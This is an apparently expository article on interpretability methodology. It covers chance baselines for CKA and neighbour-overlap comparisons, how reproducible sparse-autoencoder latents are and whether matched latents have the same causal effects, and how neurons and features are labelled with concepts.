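Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.30 and a large model's best layer scores 0.36, with chance levels of 0.05 and 0.06. Calibrating these layers alone gives about 0.26 and 0.32, so the large model is ahead. But if each model also has a layer whose activations occupy many more directions, the chance levels for those layers might be 0.10 in the small model and 0.25 in the large one. Calibrating the maximum score across layers uses these higher chance levels and gives 0.22 and 0.15, which puts the small model ahead.

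Shi and colleagues found similar results in real models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA within four families of language models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". But their explanation isn't complete, because calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which they hadn't predicted. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each, too few for a trend in either family to be statistically significant.

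The trend in neighbour overlap is fragile too. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00. Shuffling can't detect this problem, because it calibrates scores computed with whatever preprocessing the researcher chose. A model can also score lower just because it is more sensitive to how captions are worded, since the activation for a single caption reflects both the scene and the wording (*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, 2026).

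The agreement between text and image models is well above chance and at least partly reflects broad categories. Whether it grows as models improve depends on the choice of layers, the preprocessing and the size of the neighbourhoods.

### Debiased CKA

The diagonal causes the inflation, so debiased CKA leaves it out and makes small adjustments for the column means. Its average score for unrelated activations is exactly zero, and individual scores can be slightly negative. With 1,024 inputs, chance scores for one pair of layers have a standard deviation of about 0.0014.

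Murphy and colleagues used debiased CKA to compare image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity. Such recordings have few inputs and many measurements, which badly inflates ordinary CKA. Ordinary CKA stayed high even when they shuffled the brain data or replaced it with random numbers, while debiased CKA fell to zero. On the real, unshuffled data, debiased CKA showed a small similarity for the brain scans (fMRI) and none for the magnetic recordings (MEG), although ordinary CKA was high for both.

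Gröger and colleagues found that debiased CKA closely matched their calibrated version for a single pair of layers, so it is a simpler choice in that case. Debiasing doesn't correct for picking the best of many layers, and it applies only to CKA.

The two approaches should also nearly agree on trends, because calibration has almost nothing left to subtract. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in every family. But Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced the correlation between debiased CKA and capability from 0.65 to −0.01. They pooled the families rather than treating each separately, but that doesn't obviously explain why subtracting a threshold close to zero would make so much difference.

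### Similarity already present in the inputs

Shuffling and debiasing test whether two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways, but not whether they learned to do so. Two photographs of the sea have similar pixels, so they are likely to have similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. Shuffling destroys this match along with any match the networks learned, so two networks that merely preserve the similarities between their inputs can score far above the shuffled baseline. Gröger and colleagues did find calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks, but their inputs were Gaussian noise, which has none of the structure of photographs.

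Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, subtract the similarity of the inputs before comparing the networks. Let K₀ be the table of dot products between the raw inputs. They replace each network's table K with

K − a × K₀

where the number a makes the remaining entries as small as possible overall. They do the same for the other network, with its own value of a, and compute CKA from what is left after a technical adjustment.

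They tried this on the first layer of ResNet-18. Two copies with large random changes to every weight had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained copy and the same copy after further training on similar images had a CKA of 0.95. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72, which is a more sensible order. The test used only 20 images, so some of the original 0.99 may be width inflation.

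A larger test used 50 pairs of networks, with one network in each pair trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10. Both datasets contain everyday images, so the early layers should have learned similar things. In the third and fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA was not significantly higher for any trained pair than for pairs of random networks, while the corrected score was significantly higher for all 50. In the last four blocks, neither score distinguished the trained pairs from random ones.

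If a task requires a network to preserve some of the similarities between its inputs, the correction subtracts those too. A low corrected score shows that the networks have little in common beyond their inputs, but the similarities they preserve from those inputs may still be useful.

### Networks with random weights

Another baseline is a network with random weights, which keeps the architecture and inputs but removes everything training contributed. The ResNet-18 results show why CKA needs this baseline. If two random networks can score 0.99 in an early layer, a high score there is poor evidence of shared learning, whether it compares two trained networks or a trained network and an untrained one.

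In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this baseline to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights, then picked 100 latents at random from each SAE. For each latent, a language model read texts that strongly activated it and wrote an explanation. The model then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the latent. Better judgements gave the latent a higher interpretability score.

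The scores were similar for trained and random models, especially among larger models. In a control where each word received fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. Unlike this control, the random models still treat the same word consistently. One latent from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", and another on "papers". These latents are easy to explain correctly even though the model didn't learn them.

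Heap and colleagues could tell trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. Latents from random models mostly activated on one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained models covered more words in later layers. Some of these broader latents were still easy to explain. The study shows that a high average score is weak evidence that SAEs have found something meaningful in a trained model. It doesn't show that they find nothing meaningful there, and Heap and colleagues say so.

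In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move only if their cosine with their starting values stayed at or above 0.8. In a third, the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, stayed random. Most of the tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model.

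| Test | SAE with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts by changing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row involves intervening on the model, so even a causal test can need a random baseline. But the version with limited movement isn't fully random, because the decoder could still learn a good deal within the limit. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to that value. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's stream of 2,304 numbers typically have a cosine of around 0.02. A strong result for this version therefore doesn't show that learning was unnecessary.

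Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, some of them much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the common ones. An SAE can reconstruct data better than a random one and still miss most of the directions it was supposed to find.

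### Above chance, but with no effect

None of these baselines measures how the activations affect the output. Suppose two trained networks each have 100 hidden neurons, with independent activations of equal variance. 98 of the neurons have identical activations in both networks, but the other two in one network are unrelated to the other two in the other network. CKA is then about 0.98. On 10,000 inputs the chance level is 0.01, so the score would easily pass a shuffling test, and debiasing would hardly change it. If the 98 shared neurons also reflect something that both networks learned, correcting for the inputs needn't lower the score much, and networks with random weights wouldn't match it. But if each network's readout uses only the two neurons that differ, the networks' outputs are unrelated.

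## Are two feature directions that point the same way the same feature?

Researchers who compare single features instead of whole layers usually compare SAE latents, and often treat a high cosine similarity between two decoder directions as a match.

An SAE reconstructs a layer's activation *a* in two steps. The encoder gives each latent *j* an activation *h*ⱼ, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions:

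*h*ⱼ = max(0, *w*ⱼ · *a* + *b*ⱼ)

reconstruction of *a* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + a constant vector

Here *w*ⱼ is the latent's encoder direction, *b*ⱼ is a learned number, and *d*ⱼ is the decoder direction, which has length 1. Training reduces the squared distance between *a* and its reconstruction. In the original design, it also reduces the sum of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations for each token. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used 16,384 latents for GPT-2's stream of 768 numbers and kept 64 active at a time.

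Training an SAE to keep few latents active affects which directions it learns. Suppose (0, 1) is the direction for "starts with L", (1, 0) is the direction for "lion", and the word "lion" produces the activation (3, 4). An SAE with these two directions needs latent activations of 3 and 4, a total of 7. An SAE with a latent in the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs only one activation of 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the combined latent has the lower penalty, so training favours it. The "starts with L" latent then doesn't activate on "lion", which researchers call absorption.

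### How researchers match latents

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latents from two SAEs have to be matched before they can be compared. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Gerasimov and colleagues used only the decoder and matched each direction to the nearest one in the other SAE, again with a threshold of 0.7. This gave almost the same matches as the Hungarian algorithm.

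Researchers look for a known feature, such as a direction planted in artificial data, by finding the decoder direction nearest to it. They count the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between the two directions is above a fixed value, such as 0.9.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in a large model. Among 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the one nearest to a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. But a cosine far above chance doesn't show when the two latents are active or how they affect the output.

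### Three kinds of similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues define a separate similarity for each of these properties. Let *e*ⱼ be the change in the model's output when someone subtracts latent *j*'s contribution, *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, from the activation. Averaging over many tokens,

decoder similarity = *d*ⱼ · *d*ₖ

activation similarity = mean of *h*ⱼ*h*ₖ / √(mean of *h*ⱼ² × mean of *h*ₖ²)

causal similarity = mean of *e*ⱼ · *e*ₖ / √(mean of |*e*ⱼ|² × mean of |*e*ₖ|²)

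Each of these is a cosine. Activation similarity, for instance, is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations on every token.

Decoder and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small examples. In one, the activations all lie along a single direction. One latent is active when the signal along that direction is 2 or less and the other when it is above 2, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. In the other, two latents are always equally active but have perpendicular decoder directions, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

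Absorption produces a milder form of the same mismatch. Suppose one SAE has a "starts with L" latent that fires on every such word, and another SAE's version matches it except that it doesn't fire on "lion". Their decoder directions can be identical, but if "lion" accounts for half of the first latent's total squared activation, their activation similarity is √0.5, or about 0.71.

Causal similarity has a simple relation to the other two if the output is a linear function of the activation. Let *J* be the matrix that turns a change in the activation into a change in the output. Removing latent *j* then changes the output by −*h*ⱼ*Jd*ⱼ, and

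causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine between *Jd*ⱼ and *Jd*ₖ

The cosine in this formula is measured after the readout, so it isn't the ordinary decoder cosine. It can't exceed 1, so causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity, and latents that are never active together have a causal similarity of zero. This last result doesn't depend on linearity. Removing an inactive latent changes nothing, so on every token at least one of the two effects is zero.

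This makes causal similarity a strict criterion. If one latent raises the logit of "France" in sentences about Paris and another does so in sentences about Lyon, their causal similarity is zero. The two could still be interchangeable for steering the model by adding a direction to the residual stream, but not for removing what the model does with Paris.

### Nearly parallel directions with opposite effects

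Two latents can push the output in opposite ways even when the cosine between their directions is close to 1. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a dot product of 0.99, and the square of each length is 1.01, so their cosine is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. If later layers read only the second number, one latent raises the output and the other lowers it by the same amount for the same activation. The cosine after the readout is −1, so if the latents are always equally active, their causal similarity is also −1.

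Replacing 0.1 with a small enough number brings the decoder cosine as close to 1 as we like, but the effects remain exactly opposed. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do if the readout adds the two numbers.

Real networks aren't linear, so *J* changes from one activation to the next. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the resulting error, but their bound holds only if the network's curvature is limited along the whole path from the original activation to the altered one. In trained models, they measure activation similarity and some decoder similarity but not causal similarity, so their experiments don't show how often trained latents behave like the ones in the example.

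### The cosine depends on the coordinates

The example also shows why the ordinary cosine is partly arbitrary. Since later layers don't use the first number, the network could store it at a hundredth of its size without changing its outputs. The two directions would become (0.01, 0.1) and (0.01, −0.1), and their cosine would change from 0.98 to −0.98.

Even when a language model uses every coordinate, its last layer has the same freedom as the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that any invertible change to the final activations leaves the model's probabilities the same if the token directions change to match, though cosines can change a great deal. Ordinary training may still favour some coordinates over others, so the usual cosine could still be meaningful, but the model's behaviour gives no reason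 to prefer it to a cosine computed in other coordinates.

Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 to let meaning decide. They wanted concepts that can vary freely, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it is male or female, to have perpendicular directions. Their "causal inner product" aims to achieve this by using Σ, the covariance matrix of the token directions over the whole vocabulary. For two directions in the final activation, the corresponding similarity is

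*d*ⱼᵀΣ*d*ₖ / √(*d*ⱼᵀΣ*d*ⱼ × *d*ₖᵀΣ*d*ₖ)

This is the correlation, across all tokens, between the logit changes that the two directions cause. It stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates. If the token directions vary only in their second number, it correctly gives −1 for (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). It equals the cosine after the readout from the linear formula, except that it first subtracts the average logit change, which has no effect on the probabilities.

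However, the construction achieves less than its name suggests. It assumes that each concept has a single direction, and that moving along this direction doesn't change the probabilities of other concepts. It also assumes that concepts that can vary freely are statistically independent across tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, where each of the many word fragments and rare names counts as much as "the". Even if the concepts are independent, requiring their directions to be perpendicular doesn't determine a unique inner product, so Σ is a further choice. And most SAEs read from middle layers, where the path to the logits isn't linear.

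A more general criticism draws on *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), which concludes that the idea that concepts are directions is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one. These hypotheses differ on which representations count as the same. If so, someone who asks whether two directions are alike first has to decide which changes of coordinates to ignore.

### How many latents recur?

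Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn substantially different sets of latents, which we wouldn't expect if SAEs found the features that a network really uses. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of theirs.

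Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the other SAE was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

A shared seed can also make SAEs look more alike. Other researchers had successfully matched SAE latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned that those SAEs had all started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on it.

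Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each latent recurs by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Latents recurred more often than in Pythia, perhaps partly because the matching criterion was looser, since it ignores encoder directions, and because the SAE was smaller.

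Unstable latents seem to matter less individually. They were active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and more often responded to punctuation or word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in activity, but removing the stable latents still damaged the model's predictions much more.

As a group, the unstable latents occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 ordinary features and another 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs found the ordinary features almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. A few latents can divide a plane in many ways, and each run divided it differently. Two latents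 from different runs can therefore have a low cosine similarity even when their groups occupy much the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stability largely disappeared for SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, so stability can distinguish trained from random models where automatic interpretability scores often can't.

Changing the size of an SAE also changes its features. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues argued from this that latents are not canonical units of analysis. A latent in a small SAE may correspond to several more specific ones in a larger SAE, and a second SAE trained on the decoder directions can break latents down further. Suppose a larger SAE splits a latent into two that share its direction, with half of the original's squared activation going to each. Each new latent has a decoder similarity of 1 with the original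 but an activation similarity of 0.71, and the activation similarity between the two new latents is zero.

The answer also depends on the similarity measure. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 latents on a tiny language model, TinyStories-1M. Only about 1% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, but around 30% had one with an activation similarity that high. Most of the latents in that 30% were therefore active on much the same tokens as a latent with a clearly different decoder direction.

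Both figures should be compared with what chance would produce. With 64 random directions in 64 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.3, so the observed average of 0.44 isn't very impressive. Activation similarity is also positive by chance because activations are never negative. Two unrelated latents that are each active on a quarter of tokens, always at the same strength, have an activation similarity of 0.25. Using ordinary correlation, which subtracts the means, lowered the average similarity of the matched latents from 0.57 to 0.48.

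For GPT-2, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, Suvorikova and colleagues measured the mismatch between SAEs rather than counting recurring latents. They allowed each latent's share of its SAE's squared activation to be split among several counterparts, then measured the mismatch that remained. The weakest latents, with 10% of the squared activation in total, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch, while the strongest, with 50%, accounted for 16–29%. This fits the finding that infrequent latents are less stable. But the method blurs matches. When they compared a Pythia SAE with itself, less than 30% of the weight matched latents to themselves.

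A correspondence can also be lopsided. In TinyStories-1M, two latents from different runs both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, nearly 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight. A yes-or-no threshold would hide that difference.

### Do matched latents have the same effect?

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports the most direct test. Li removed a latent from an image-processing network, recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matching latent from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. For example, a match that changed the output in the same direction but by half as much would just pass.

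Li ran the test on layers of two networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each of the three settings had 2,560 pairs, matched by decoder cosine using the Hungarian algorithm. The table also gives results for pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7.

| Setting | All pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of those, pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 | 208 (41%) |
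| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 70% | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

No pair with either cosine at or below 0.7 passed in any of these settings, so a low cosine reliably indicated that the effects differed. A cosine above 0.7 was a much less reliable sign that the effects matched, especially at layer 6. When Li paired latents with the wrong partners from the same trained SAE, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so the successes were not due to chance.

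In another control, Li isolated the encoder's role by copying each SAE and shuffling the copy's encoder directions among its latents, while keeping all the decoder directions unchanged. Every latent then had a partner in the copy with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but the partner was active on different parts of the images. None of the 640 pairs tested in each setting passed.

There is a simple reason why 0.7 is too low. Let *c* be the decoder cosine of a pair, *s* its activation similarity, and *r* the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. Applying Li's error measure to what the latents add at their own layer, before any later processing, gives

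error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcs*

The error is smallest when *r* = *cs*, where it equals 1 − (*cs*)². It falls below 0.25 only if the product of the decoder cosine and the activation similarity is at least 0.87. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the latents are always active together. These figures are for the layer itself. Later layers could shrink the difference, but apparently they seldom did.

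Stricter thresholds worked much better. Li used a separate setting to choose minimum cosines of 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. In the three main settings, this rule was wrong for 2.2–3.4% of pairs. That overall error rate makes the task look harder than it was, because at layer 6, predicting that no pair had the same effect would have been wrong for only 12%. The rule missed 53 of the 304 layer 6 pairs that did have the same effect, but it wrongly accepted only four.

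Predicting the outcome from the error at the layer was even more accurate, and was wrong for only 0.9–1.3% of pairs. This method requires running the network up to that layer to collect activations, but not running the later layers after each removal. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it took an extra 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with about 1.1 seconds for the full test.

Li did find one pair that nearly matched at the layer but had clearly different effects on the output, with errors of 0.18 and 0.45. The difference persisted on images Li hadn't used to select the pair. This is a mild version of the problem with (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), where later layers respond mainly to the small difference between two directions. The problem seems to have been rare in these networks, but two of the three settings had only one layer after the edit, which left little room for the network to amplify a small difference.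 The SAEs also learned from only 4,000 images. The rates may be quite different for language models.

### Matching a latent to a known direction

Choosing latents by their cosine with a known direction can miss much of that direction's effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a direction that a probe had found to separate true statements from false ones. Removing the whole direction from a language model's residual stream changed its answer on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 SAE latents closest to the direction changed 6.8%, and removing 16 chosen for both closeness and a large gradient changed 12.1%. Removing 16 random latents changed 0.7%. So cosine found relevant latents, but combining it with the gradient, which carries information about the output, found a set with more effect.

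Selecting only the nearest latents can also miss ones that matter jointly. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* points out that two earlier latents can together activate a later one even if each has a low cosine with it. For example, the sum of 16 perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of only 0.25 with each of them.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, independent researcher Bal (2026) found a different failure in SAEs trained on a toy model that squeezes 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of the 22 latents matched to well-represented features were never active when their feature was present on its own. Bal reports only one of those 17 matches as above the 0.90 threshold, so the count is a poor guide to how often good matches fail. When Bal repeated the experiment with tighter control over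 the computation, 18 matches passed the threshold and 3 of them were inactive. These results come from one run of a toy model, so neither figure is strong evidence about SAEs for real models.

This happened because the toy model stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned only one latent for each line. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so the latent counted as a nearly perfect match for both features, even though it could be active for only one. It was useless for detecting the other, but subtracting the latent's direction did raise that feature, so the same match could fail for monitoring and still work for steering. Keeping the sign would have exposed the problem.

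### Do reconstruction and sparsity predict usefulness?

Matching features across SAEs takes extra work, so researchers often judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations and how few latents it needs. These measures are also proxies, and an SAE can even score better on them while recovering fewer features. In Bal's toy model, the SAE with the most accurate reconstruction had 13 active latents and recovered 11% of the well-represented features. An SAE with 4 active latents recovered all of them, despite having about 34 times the reconstruction error. Only 1.6 features were present at a time on average, so 13 latents could combine to reconstruct the activations in ways that had little to do with the features.

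Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar trade-off in GPT-2. When they raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, the variance explained by the SAEs rose from 86% to 90%, but the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50%. An older type of SAE with 62 active latents explained 83% of the variance, but 81% of its latents were stable.

Reconstruction can also stop improving long before the learned directions settle. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, reaching a cosine of 0.73, about 2.4 times the random level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that after short training, reconstruction can look finished while decoder similarity is still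 within 1.5% of the level for random directions.

The largest test of these proxies is SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations that Karvonen and colleagues applied to more than 200 SAEs in 2025. Bal cites its main finding, that better scores on the usual proxies don't reliably bring better practical performance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked how much the practical measures vary when repeated on the same SAE, whether they track the truth on artificial SAEs, and whether they can tell early training from late. Two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them. Noise in a practical measure weakens its correlation with any proxy, so reconstruction and sparsity may predict usefulness better than the benchmark suggests. But benchmark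 noise can't explain the toy model result, where the true features were known and the SAE with the best reconstruction found the fewest of them.

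## Does resembling a concept or an answer show what a component does?

Comparing two latents can show that they are alike, but not what either one does. To learn what a component does, researchers usually compare it with something that already has a meaning. They label a neuron or latent with the concept that best matches its activity, or they attribute an answer to an attention head because the head's output points in the answer's direction.

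### Matching a neuron to a concept

Labelling a neuron means comparing its activations with a list of which inputs contain a concept, as in the earlier example with six animal pictures. That list can come from human raters, an existing labelled dataset or another model. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that evaluations from 19 earlier studies fit this description, although the studies used very different scores and seldom justified their choice.

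Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 scores through two sanity checks, starting from the concept that fits each neuron best. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, like calling a cat neuron a "black cat" neuron. The extra labels test adds false labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many labels, which makes it too broad, like calling the same neuron an "animal" neuron. A useful score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations of ideal neurons.

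Five scores clearly passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, the F1-score and the overlap score from the six-picture example. The most common method failed. In this method, people check whether the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly contain the concept. Extra labels never lowered this score, because nobody looks at the inputs where the neuron is inactive. With the six pictures, "animal" would score 3/3 for a neuron that is active only on pets.

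Some studies of language models save effort by computing correlation on a sample that is half top-activating inputs and half random ones. In the extra labels test, this score dropped for only 60% of neurons, while the ordinary correlation dropped for more than 99%. Rare concepts cause most of the failures. If a neuron is active on one input in 10,000, doubling the number of labels changes plain accuracy by only 0.0001. This is a serious problem for SAE latents, which are usually active on few tokens.

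Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also evaluated the scores on neurons with known meanings, mostly in the last layer of classifiers, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how reliably the correct pairs received the highest scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Pearson correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and the top-activations method 0.67. These figures probably overstate how well the scores work on neurons in hidden layers, which may not each correspond to a single concept.

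### Adding a constant to every activation

The cosine has a defect that neither sanity check reveals. The next layer multiplies a neuron's activation by a weight *w* and adds a bias *b*. If the neuron's activation rises by 1 on every input, the product rises by *w*, and subtracting *w* from *b* restores the original result. The network computes the same function, but the neuron's cosine with each concept has changed.

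Suppose a collection has two photographs of owls, two of sparrows and one of a car, and a neuron has activation 1 on the owls and 0 on the rest. The lists for the concepts "owl" and "bird" are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0).

| Activations | Cosine with "owl" | Cosine with "bird" | Pearson with "owl" | Pearson with "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
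| (2, 2, 1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

After the shift, the cosine is highest for "bird", even though the neuron still distinguishes owls from everything else. As the constant grows, the activations become nearly equal in relative terms, and the cosine with any concept approaches the square root of the share of inputs that contain it, which is 0.63 for "owl" and 0.89 for "bird". The most common concept therefore ends up with the highest score. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's mean before computing the cosine, so adding a constant doesn't change it.

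Oikarinen and colleagues made the same change in a network trained on photographs of birds, with neurons that stand for named features. On their test with known meanings, the cosine's result fell from 0.8985 to 0.0443, while the Pearson correlation's stayed at 0.8883 and none of the other scores changed. Those figures come from their table. Their text instead gives the drop as 99.07% to 0.93%, but the cosine becomes useless in both versions.

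The defect matters less for a latent that is zero on nearly every input, because its mean activation is close to zero and the two scores are nearly equal. An ordinary neuron can have a large mean activation, so Pearson correlation is safer for neurons.

### Top examples from a single dataset

A convincing label can also depend on which inputs the researcher used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before SAEs became popular. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

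Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets, but they also found one in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction in activation space. A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that neuron for anything in particular. Across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

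Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with a shared subject. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one dataset are mostly unrelated to those in another. The study covered only 25 neurons, and the annotators knew which dataset they were reading. Still, repeating the search on a second dataset takes little effort and would have shown that neuron 221's label was wrong.

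### Labels for inputs and labels for effects

Even a label that fits every input describes only when a neuron is active, and the neuron's effect on the output can be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and pushes the model towards the concept of war. Only together do these facts suggest that the feature contributes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

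One study tested feature labels in two ways. To test how well a label described the feature's inputs, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. To test how well it described the feature's effect, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked another language model which of the three sets of text matched the label. For latents from the residual stream of Gemma-2, labels based on top-activating inputs led to the right choice 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on the tokens that a latent's direction promotes did better, at 57%, but usually described the inputs less well. Combining both kinds of information generally gave the best labels on both tests.

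The two kinds of label often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests, and found them similar in 41 cases and unrelated in 13. In the rest, one label was more general than the other or each described a different aspect of the latent. Prompts built from the promoted tokens also activated 62% of the residual-stream latents that had never been active on the researchers' dataset, which is another sign of how much an activation-based label depends on the data.

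Some latents have a simple effect but no simple description of their inputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one that makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple feature in common. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the same study found that several input-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score. Selecting latents by how well their labels fit the inputs could therefore favour the wrong ones for controlling the model.

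Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents in Gemma-2 an input score and an output score. The input score is high if the tokens that most activate a latent are also the ones its direction promotes. The output score is high if amplifying the latent after a neutral phrase makes the promoted tokens more likely. Few latents scored high on both. High input scores typically appeared in the first half of the network, and high output scores in the last third.

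One early latent was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school". The latent affected the output by promoting what usually follows "primary". A later latent with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write sensible sentences about hair.

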